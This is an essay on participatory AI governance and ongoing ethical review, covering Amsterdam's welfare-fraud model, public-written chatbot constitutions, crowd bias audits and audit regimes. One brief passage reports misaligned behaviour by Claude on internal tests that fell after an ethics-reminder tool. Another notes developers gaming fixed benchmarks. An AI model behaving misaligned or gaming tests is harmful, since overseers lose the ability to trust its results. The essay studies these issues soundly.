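Mushkani's survey of 131 participatory AI projects shows who took part and at what stage, but not how many projects changed a decision. The survey combines 95 projects from an earlier review with others found through keyword searches, links from civic technology groups and public registers of algorithms. Mushkani searched mostly in English and German, and the United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the projects.

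Participants often had considerable formal power in the projects that Mushkani surveyed. Mushkani classified 39 as led by communities, 26 as co-design, 22 as participatory governance and only six as public consultation. The survey includes only projects in which people had a documented say, so it cannot show how common that is. By comparison, only eight of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed let people influence the model. Even in Mushkani's favourable sample, people helped to define the problem in 85 projects and to develop the model in only nine.

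Participation can change a system's design, an organisation's decision about whether to use it, or what happens to the people it affects. For example, claimants might change the design of a fraud-detection tool by persuading a benefits office to remove age from it, or change the office's decision by persuading it not to buy the tool. Neither change shows that fewer honest claimants lose their rent money. Showing that would require comparing claimants' outcomes, because caseworkers who check claims without the tool also make mistakes.

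Changes in design are the easiest to document. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes two years of work with 30 community organisations in Montréal to retrain a model that generates pictures of public spaces. Residents at a workshop then made 2,100 judgements comparing the old and new versions. They favoured the retrained model in 700, the original in 300 and neither in 1,100, more than half of the total.

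### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to replace caseworkers in the first screening of welfare applications and pick out those that investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank records or visit a home unannounced, and payments may stop during an investigation. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city hoped for fewer investigations, with more of them justified.

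In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council called for the project to stop. According to an account of the project on Openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, objected to the lack of democratic control, and thought the use of personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

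A calculation supports the last objection. Among 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent. A model that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest applicants would flag 24 fraudulent applications and about 49 honest ones. Smart Check's real figures would differ because it looked for serious errors as well as fraud. Even so, making the model equally accurate for every group would not answer the objection.

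The city removed age and some other variables and continued with the project. Its data scientists then tested the model for bias, and journalists later analysed the results. The table combines figures from the Pulitzer Center and from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Who or what screened the applications | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
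|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, tested in 2022 | Men (by 14%), people without Dutch citizenship (by 30%) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often) |
| Adjusted model, before the pilot | Men, though the gaps by nationality had largely closed |
| Adjusted model, in the 2023 pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

To adjust the model, the city changed how much weight each past case had in training. For instance, among applicants with serious errors, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. This closed the gap the city was targeting but widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

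The city also chose which kind of unfairness to measure. It compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, which for the first model was 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. If it had compared the share of each group's flags that were wrong, Dutch applicants would have seemed worse off, at 39.6% compared with 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants. Benefit recipients could reasonably have had a say in which measure to use.

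In the pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. Accounts differ on how well it performed. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that, in the city's evaluation, the model appeared to do better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. According to Lighthouse, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

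In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. City councillors backed him in April 2024. The Participation Council most clearly influenced the design, since its advice led the city to drop variables. Its influence on the decision to stop is harder to establish. The city had continued for 20 months after the Participation Council objected and stopped only after the pilot. Earlier in November 2023, an outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had also recommended stopping. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the politicians' concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. That is plausible, but it does not show that the project would have survived without the objection.

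There is no evidence that applicants are now better off. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told the journalists that the council had always called that process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and paperwork instead. Smart Check cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

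Other benefit recipients object to welfare AI itself as well as to its details. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* summarises a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust in the AI only slightly and did not change their fundamental rejection of it.

### Public votes on a chatbot's principles

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write principles for a chatbot. They used Constitutional AI, a training method in which the developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. An AI model uses the list to choose the better of two answers, and training then steers the chatbot towards the chosen answers.

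For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, though not necessarily by race. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Each had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

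The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, along with some demands that this kind of training could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity." That left 275. Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and the researchers gave each statement a score for consensus:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

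About 65% of participants were in group A. If 95% of that group and 40% of group B agreed with a statement, about three-quarters of all participants would support it, but its score would be only 0.38. A statement that 86% of each group supported would score 0.74. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at about 0.72.

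*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the experiment but calls the process a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this criticism, because either group could block a statement. But it does not protect a minority too small or scattered to form a voting group. A principle about adapting to people with disabilities passed, but only because people in both groups supported it.

The public's constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's. It emphasized impartiality and accessibility more, and more of its principles described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

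- **Ability.** The models were nearly equal on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).
- **Bias.** The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.
- **Ratings by people.** Raters found the two about equally helpful. On harmlessness they slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 comparisons in 100. This result was barely significant, and the paper labels the measure inconsistently.
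- **Politics.** The public's model reflected the opinions of every American political group slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

This is good evidence that public input changed a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model does what the public asked, because Huang and colleagues did not measure how closely it followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that this question was still open. A developer's staff could also have written a principle on disability, so the lower bias may be due more to the principle's wording than to who proposed it.

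The experiment has had a modest effect on products. Anthropic said that it had added a principle on disability rights from this research to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 the company published a new, much longer constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers for their contributions. The company has since held discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It hopes, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, that these discussions "might inform" the constitution, so they are consultation in Arnstein's sense.

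One of those discussions with scholars, about a mentor's role as an outside conscience, did lead to an experiment. Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. Anthropic does not yet know how much of the drop was due to the reminder and how much to the pause in the task.

OpenAI used a different method in *Collective alignment* (2025), asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, it adopted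 some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Both companies kept the decision about which of the public's ideas to use.

### What crowds consider serious

An auditor who finds hundreds of disparities cannot investigate them all and might ask the public which matter most. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, tested whether people's priorities match the usual statistics. They had a language model play characters of different races, gender identities and political views, and make everyday choices, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. There were 20 characters in each group. For every situation, the researchers measured the gap between the groups most and least likely to choose a given action:

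disparity = highest group's rate − lowest group's rate

Researchers found 506 situations with a statistically significant disparity. They then showed 500 American adults pairs drawn from 306 of these and asked which situation in each pair should get priority in a review of AI bias.

People's priorities correlated only weakly with the size of the disparity (0.26 for political views, 0.06 for gender identity and 0.04 for race). People cared more about whether the stakes were high and whether every character in a group had made the same choice, which they took as a sign of stereotyping. These factors, together with the size of the disparity and the kind of group involved, explained 30% of the variation in priorities. An auditor who ranks cases only by a number such as the impact ratio would therefore often order them differently from the public.

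That does not make the public's order better. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed on which case was more serious only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. A small panel's ranking could therefore depend heavily on who was on it. People also overlooked some disparities because they matched a stereotype. In one case, all the non-binary characters made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones. This case ranked 276th of 306, and some participants found the characters' choice believable. Another participant rejected a result in which men called a child's caregiver more often than women did, saying that women are more attentive to children.

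Every case in the study had already passed a statistical test, so participants could not point out problems that such tests miss. They were paid online workers, not a sample of the groups whose characters they judged. Alexander and colleagues recommend using crowd rankings to guide further investigation and recording minority opinions alongside them.

### The criticism that organisations absorb participation

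Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022) against treating participation as a fix for flawed AI systems. Mushkani cites their paper among those arguing that communities may supply data or legitimacy without gaining real influence or any benefit. For example, a workshop on which variables a fraud-detection tool should use can improve the tool but make it harder to argue that an office should not use one at all.

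*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) tries to explain why this keeps happening. Public bodies have to document participation, and decide in advance what to record, such as the number of meetings or comments on particular features. A demand to abandon the system does not fit those categories, so it goes unrecorded or is recorded as one preference among many. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap". In their view, it can arise without bad faith, and more detailed records will not fix it.

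One study examined 22 documents about three American cases. Allegheny County, in Pennsylvania, uses a model to score the risk that a child is being mistreated. The county said that community engagement was a priority and cited six meetings. Its evaluation lists staff, service providers, advocates, funders and a judge as participants, but not the families whom the model scores. None of the official documents addresses the objection that the model treats poverty as a sign of mistreatment.

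The Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input. Residents spoke against it at hearings in 2020, but the city council extended it. Tawana Petty, an activist, had testified about the surveillance of Black residents, who are the majority in the city. A councillor explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool, which did not address her point. In 2021 the council passed an ordinance that requires hearings and a vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology, but the ordinance lets the police decide what counts as an emergency exception.

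Oakland, California, did better with an ordinance that requires the city council to approve surveillance technology before the police acquire it. The council must first consider the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and find that the benefits outweigh the costs.

Three cases from one country are a narrow basis for such a general theory. Pandey and Saxena say they chose the cases for their differences, and that a single co-design project with real power over a public AI system, but no outside legal authority behind it, would refute the theory. They found no such project. The study also relies on official documents, which show what an agency wrote down but not everything that influenced its officials.

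Amsterdam fits the theory only in part. The published account of Smart Check states that the Participation Council wanted the project stopped, so official records can contain a refusal. But the project stopped only after the pilot had failed. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, does not mention the council's objection. It lists the model as out of use but still includes a claim from before the pilot that the model treats most groups more equally than staff do.

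Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, defends officials on different grounds. He doubts the Participation Council would ever have accepted Smart Check and thinks earlier scandals had made its members too emotional. An organisation cannot let every consulted group block every project. But if officials expect a refusal and have already decided to ignore it, they should say so before asking people for months of their time.

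Mushkani puts more faith in records and wants every project to document who took part, at what stage, which decisions they influenced and how, so that outsiders could challenge a false claim of participation. Pandey and Saxena also want agencies to publish dissent, including demands that a system not be used, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A form that required an entry for "participants who wanted no system, and our answer" would satisfy both sides, though it would not oblige anyone to agree with those participants.

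### Where participants gained leverage

Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that Oakland met and the other two places did not. The right-hand column applies them to the fraud tool.

| Condition | In Oakland | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| The power to refuse exists in law before any particular consultation | The police need the city council's approval | No purchase of a scoring tool without a public vote |
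| The overseers are independent of the agency | The commission is separate from the police | Claimants' representatives do not depend on the office for their seats |
| The agency has to justify the system | The council must find that benefits outweigh costs | The office must show that the tool helps more than it harms |
| Scrutiny continues | The city council receives annual reports | The tool's approval lapses unless the council renews it |

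Oakland's residents won these powers through years of organising. Philadelphia's residents had similarly won partnership by threatening a protest, and Scandinavian workers had relied on their unions. But Oakland's commission only advises, and the elected council has the final say. Plaintiffs in a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the City Attorney's Office of withholding documents that the commission had requested. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff to pursue such requests.

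Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise the city but could not block the fraud tool pilot, and it ceased to exist in 2024. Claimants who want lasting influence over such a tool therefore need a budget for their own staff and a legal right to see the records, as well as a place in meetings.

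## Keeping ethical review going after a system is approved

A council that approves the fraud tool in January may be running a different tool by June. The vendor may have updated it, caseworkers may have found shortcuts, and a new benefit may have brought in claimants whose records nobody tested. Many writers on AI ethics conclude that ethical review should be a continuing process and not a checklist completed once. Their argument has four premises:

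1. Systems and their uses change after approval.
2. Some harms appear only in use.
3. Values conflict in ways that no list can settle.
4. Developers learn to pass fixed tests.

### How well the premises hold

The evidence of change is strong for the most capable models. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that in less than a year ChatGPT got a new underlying model and the ability to read and produce images. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that a major new model appears about every 110 days. Uses also change while a model stays the same. In 2023 a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, which people had assumed a text-only model could not do.

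If a developer replaces its model every six weeks and an auditor examines it once a year, the audited version is in use for about 12% of the year. With a release every 110 days, the share is 30%. On the six-week schedule, an audit that starts on release day and takes 14 weeks will end two weeks after the developer has replaced the model a second time. The 12% figure overstates the loss, because much of what an auditor learns about one version, such as how the company trains and tests it, will still apply to the next. The problem is also smaller for a simple scoring formula, which may not change for years.

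The bias in Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model changed direction between the last tests and the pilot, which supports the premise about harms in use. Mökander and Axente (2021) note in *Ethics-based auditing of automated decision-making systems* that traditional audits assume later conditions will resemble test conditions. But people often blame "use" for harms that a better first test would have caught, such as errors about seasonal workers. The premise is also a reason to measure what happens to claimants, and more meetings about ethics can't replace that measurement.

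Conflict between values is a weak reason for continuing review. No setting of the triage tool can make all its error rates equal across groups, and Mökander and Axente accept that an audit can at best reach an imperfect resolution that people can defend in public. But a health ministry can choose a setting once, publish its reasons and revisit the choice only if the facts or the law change. Reopening it every month would not remove the conflict, and would give more influence to people with the most time to attend meetings.

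Fixed tests encourage gaming. Manheim and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark for which OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers. They add that a numerical limit encourages companies to stop just inside it. Testing more often with the same questions does not solve this, because each round reveals more of them. New questions help only if attempts are limited. The unrepaired fraud tool had a 13% chance of passing a repeat test on 50 claims. If the vendor can try again every month until the tool passes, the chance of passing within a year rises to 1 − 0.87¹², or 81%.

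### Calendars, triggers and constant monitoring

Company auditors typically review high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues compare this schedule with faster methods for frontier developers.

| Method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | Predictable, and staff can sustain it | Findings may be out of date for months |
| Quarterly audit | Faults persist for less time | Takes staff away from safety work |
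| Review after a set event | Goes where the risk has just changed; a quick one takes six to eight weeks | Somebody has to notice and report the event |
| Constant automated monitoring | Finds problems within days, with little work for the staff under review | Expensive to build, and somebody has to check the monitor |

The benefits office handles 200,000 honest claims a year, so an update that doubles the tool's false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% would add 2,000 wrongful flags a year. If the update arrives at a random time, an average of about 1,000 more people will be wrongly flagged before a yearly audit begins, 250 before a quarterly one and 20 before a weekly count. A review triggered by the update could start before anyone is harmed, provided the vendor announces the update.

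With any of these methods, the office also has to wait for investigators to determine which flagged claims were honest. If that takes six weeks, another 230 people are affected. Once the office has a weekly count, speeding up investigations helps more than counting daily.

A monitor also needs a well-chosen alarm threshold. At the 1% rate, the tool flags about 38 honest claims a week. An alarm set at 60 would go off by chance roughly once in 20 years, and would go off in 98 weeks out of 100 if the rate doubled. But if the rate rose to 10% only for seasonal workers, who make up 2% of claimants, the total would reach only about 45 and the alarm would seldom go off. The office therefore needs a separate count for them. It has to limit the number of such counts, though, because twenty weekly counts, each with a 1 in 40 chance of a false alarm, would produce 26 false alarms a year, and staff would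 soon ignore them.

How often to repeat a review also depends on what the auditor examines. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, findings about controls such as access and logging more slowly, and findings about the board's oversight slowest. Auditors can sensibly review governance yearly and check error rates much more often.

### What AstraZeneca's ethics audit involved

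Ethics-based auditing is the most developed proposal for reviewing systems throughout their lives. Auditors follow a structured process to assess whether an organisation's conduct or systems fit stated ethical principles, including principles that go beyond the law. Mökander and Axente want the process to include some real-time monitoring of a system's effects. They think the auditor's main job is to prompt ethical discussion at key points in development and to ensure that records exist for anyone who asks questions later.

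The best-documented case is AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 employees that published five principles for data and AI in November 2020. Mökander and Floridi observed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an audit (*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, 2022). They joined meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people.

The audit itself took 14 weeks in late 2021. An outside firm reviewed how the company governed AI and then examined selected projects in depth through interviews and sample documents. It did not test models or inspect code. "I don't see what this has to do with AI," one participant said. The work took about 2,000 person-hours, and roughly four full-time staff were already putting the principles into practice across the company.

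Most of the difficulties were managerial:

- **Deciding what counted as AI.** One manager insisted that his or her team only used long-established statistics. The company gave up on a definition and listed examples instead. A routine statistical test was out of scope, but an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial was in. It still had no full inventory of its systems, so the auditors relied on business units to help choose the projects, and a unit could have put forward its best.
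- **Agreeing on what risk meant.** Research staff tended to think of harm to patients, while sales staff thought of money and contracts.
- **Seeing inside suppliers' systems.** Neither the company nor the auditors could fully examine how outside firms had trained the products they sold. One employee had asked a partner for its training data and failed to get it.
- **Reaching the staff.** AstraZeneca took over six months to write the principles and another year to spread them, and parts of the company still had not heard of the compliance document when the audit began.
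- **Measuring success.** The auditors asked open questions because they thought yes-or-no answers would reveal little. The drawback is that nobody can easily compare open answers from one year to the next.

In a follow-up, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2024) argue that the main purpose of measures in this field is to start debates that inform design, not to determine whether a system is "ethical". Such debates may well improve a design, but a patient has no way of telling whether they did.

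The research was not designed to measure whether the audit made any system safer or fairer. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctorate, and three of the five people who wrote the follow-up worked for the company. This was also a single audit, even if the work around it was continuous. One employee worried that preparing for the audit was distracting from its purpose. Repeating an audit of this size for a model that changes every six weeks would take about 17,000 hours a year, or ten people working full time.

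### Audit trails, standards boards and internal auditors

An auditor who arrives after a system is finished may never learn which alternatives its developers rejected. Software teams log changes to their code but seldom record the arguments behind those changes. In *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024), Wu describes three months inside a foundation's laboratory that was building a system to summarise diplomatic conferences. To decide what a summary should contain, the developers consulted a linguist, who divided conversations into questions and answers, and a debater, who divided answers into arguments and supporting facts. The developers then built both people's ideas of what matters in a discussion into the system.

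The laboratory's manager also worried that a chatbot might present a politician's personal opinion as the official position of the politician's country. He treated this as a performance problem, though it was also an ethical one. Wu therefore proposes an "ethnographic audit trail", in which a social scientist or ethicist works in the laboratory and records developers' choices and their reasons as they make them. For the fraud tool, such a record might show that somebody had set the cut-off to match the number of available investigators.

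Nobody has tested the proposal yet. It would be expensive, and companies might not admit an observer. Independence is also a problem, because an observer who gains access by helping to build a system ends up auditing their own work. Wu was a paid intern at the foundation, wrote some of the instructions for producing summaries, and found that people with more programming skill got more access.

Good records are of limited use if the auditor's criteria are out of date. Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would keep revising the standards for AI audits, as similar boards do in accounting. The board would include developers, auditors, regulators and people harmed by AI systems. Auditors would report serious failures even if the company had already fixed them, because unreported fixes hide how often the company's own checks fail.

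The proposal is less clear about who would hold power. In one passage, audits only establish facts, and regulators set the requirements. In another, standards bodies define tests that a model must pass before its development or release can continue. The proposal also leaves the board's funding and structure to negotiations that include the companies. Industry already dominates the committees that write standards for the EU's AI Act, and the same could happen here.

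Internal audit departments can work faster than outsiders. They are part of the company but report to its board, not to the managers they review. They already work behind the company's security barriers and can follow a repair from month to month. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief auditor who can bring in outside specialists. In ISO terms, the department's own work is still first-party review, so outsiders may doubt its independence. In December 2025 there was little evidence that any such assurance covered all of a frontier developer's governance.

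An internal auditor also has to check more than documents. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and a policy for handling incidents, but it failed to fix a known weakness that attackers then exploited.

### The EU's duty to monitor systems after sale

The AI Act will make some continuing review compulsory, according to the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider of a high-risk system must follow a written plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them. The limit falls to 10 days if somebody has died and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical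 infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must warn the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures.

This gives a system's maker a continuing duty and an outside body the power to act, which AstraZeneca's voluntary audit did not. But the maker does the monitoring, partly with data from its customers. One wrongly stopped rent payment might not count as a serious incident, so the authorities may never hear of a thousand such errors unless the maker looks for the pattern.

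The 2026 amendments also made the duty vaguer. The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but now has until September 2027 to issue guidance with a template instead. The starting date is also unclear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the monitoring and reporting duties as applying to AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the requirements for those products as applying only from August 2028. If both are right, providers must start monitoring compliance two years before the requirements apply.

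### The case for checklists and firm rules

Checklists can work well, which critics of "box-ticking" often forget. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has the team stop at set moments to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals adopted the checklist. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) reports a randomised trial in Norway in which surgical departments started using the checklist in random order. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) studied adoption across the whole province.

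| Study | Hospitals | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8, in eight countries | 11.0% → 7.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2, in Norway | 19.9% → 11.5% | 1.6% → 1.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101, in Ontario | 3.86% → 3.82% | 0.71% → 0.65% |

The changes in Ontario and the fall in deaths in Norway were each small enough to be due to chance. The first study had no comparison group, so other improvements may explain part of its result. Ontario's hospitals may have reported using the checklist because they were told to use it, whether or not their teams actually stopped and talked. Or they may already have been doing most of what was on the list. Either way, introducing the same checklist can be followed by a large improvement or by none.

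A surgical team goes through the same checklist at every operation. Checklists are therefore largely compatible with continuing review. A benefits office, for example, could run the same ten checks after every update to its system.

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio et al., 2020) describes a fairness checklist developed with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. At many of these companies, work on fairness depended on a few committed individuals. The practitioners thought a checklist that fitted the team's normal work could help these individuals argue for slowing a launch. They also feared that colleagues would treat it as a formality. The study did not test whether the checklist made any system fairer.

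Firm rules also have the advantage of being enforceable. New York can fine an employer for failing to publish a bias audit, but it would struggle to prove that a company had not reflected enough. If a standard told crime laboratories to "consider" a source of error but set no limit on it, they could meet the standard however large the error was. An ethics process that only requires people to consider issues has the same defect.

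Endless review can also hide the fact that no result would ever stop the system. Manheim and colleagues make this criticism of OpenAI's 2023 safety framework, which did not require the company to abandon a model that scored as high-risk. The company could instead add safeguards until it judged the risk to be below its own threshold. Repairing a dangerous model is better than releasing it unrepaired, but a company that judges its own repairs and can repeat the cycle as often as it likes never has to reject the model. Amsterdam's officials could have described the 20 months between the benefit recipients' objection and the end of the project as continuing ethical review.

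### When auditing becomes a ritual

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, is the classic account of how review stops serving its purpose. It describes Britain, where auditing had spread from company finances to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors often could not judge the work itself, so they checked the organisation's systems for controlling it. Organisations responded by producing what auditors could check. The audits reassured people whether or not the work had improved, and when an audit failed to prevent a scandal, people usually demanded more auditing.

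This is a problem for both sides of the dispute, because staff can tick a checklist without thinking and a committee can discuss fairness every month without changing a cut-off. AstraZeneca's auditors examined processes and documents but not models, which is close to what Power described. His argument also gives a reason not to respond to every failure of yearly audits by auditing quarterly.

Power's critique does not prove that auditing must become a ritual. In Gujarat, pollution fell after the rules for auditors changed, and an important part of the change was that someone measured the chimney emissions again. Audits are more likely to become rituals when nobody checks the report against what it describes. Reviewers can ask what their process has stopped or changed in the past year. If it has stopped or changed nothing, either the system is very good or the review is for show, and an outside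 recheck can help to tell which.

### A design that combines rules and review

The benefits office could combine the enforceable parts of one side with the other's attention to change. The figures in this example are invented.

| Element | What the office commits to |
|---|---|
| Fixed minimum requirements | A caseworker checks every case before a payment stops. The tool flags fewer than 1 in 100 honest claims, both overall and among seasonal workers. |
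| Named triggers | A review starts after any update, any change to the cut-off or the benefit rules, a week with 60 false alarms, or three similar complaints from advice centres. If nothing else happens, one starts after a year. |
| An owner with power to stop the system | One named official, outside the fraud team, can switch the tool off the same day without asking a committee. |
| Dated public records | Each entry gives the version, the test results, the decision, who made it and when the next review is due. Nobody deletes old entries. |

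A review may tighten a minimum requirement at any time, but only a public vote of the council can loosen one. Otherwise the office could use reviews to relax every limit it breached. The yearly review is meant to catch slow changes that don't set off a trigger, much as certifiers return for periodic checks even when a company has reported nothing.

The owner is the part of the design most likely to fail. An official who switches off the tool creates work for colleagues and embarrasses whoever bought it, so it is easier to wait for more data. One answer is a tool that switches off automatically when it breaches a minimum requirement, with the owner having to publish a reason for turning it back on. A standing board of claimants could also have the power to switch it off, in case the owner is reluctant to do so.

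The office also has to be able to stop using the tool in practice. If it has dismissed the caseworkers who used to screen claims, no official will dare to switch the tool off, even if the rules allow it. The office therefore needs to keep enough trained staff to take over. It also needs to record their errors in the same way as the tool's, because Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too. The council should include these costs in the price of the tool before it signs the contract.
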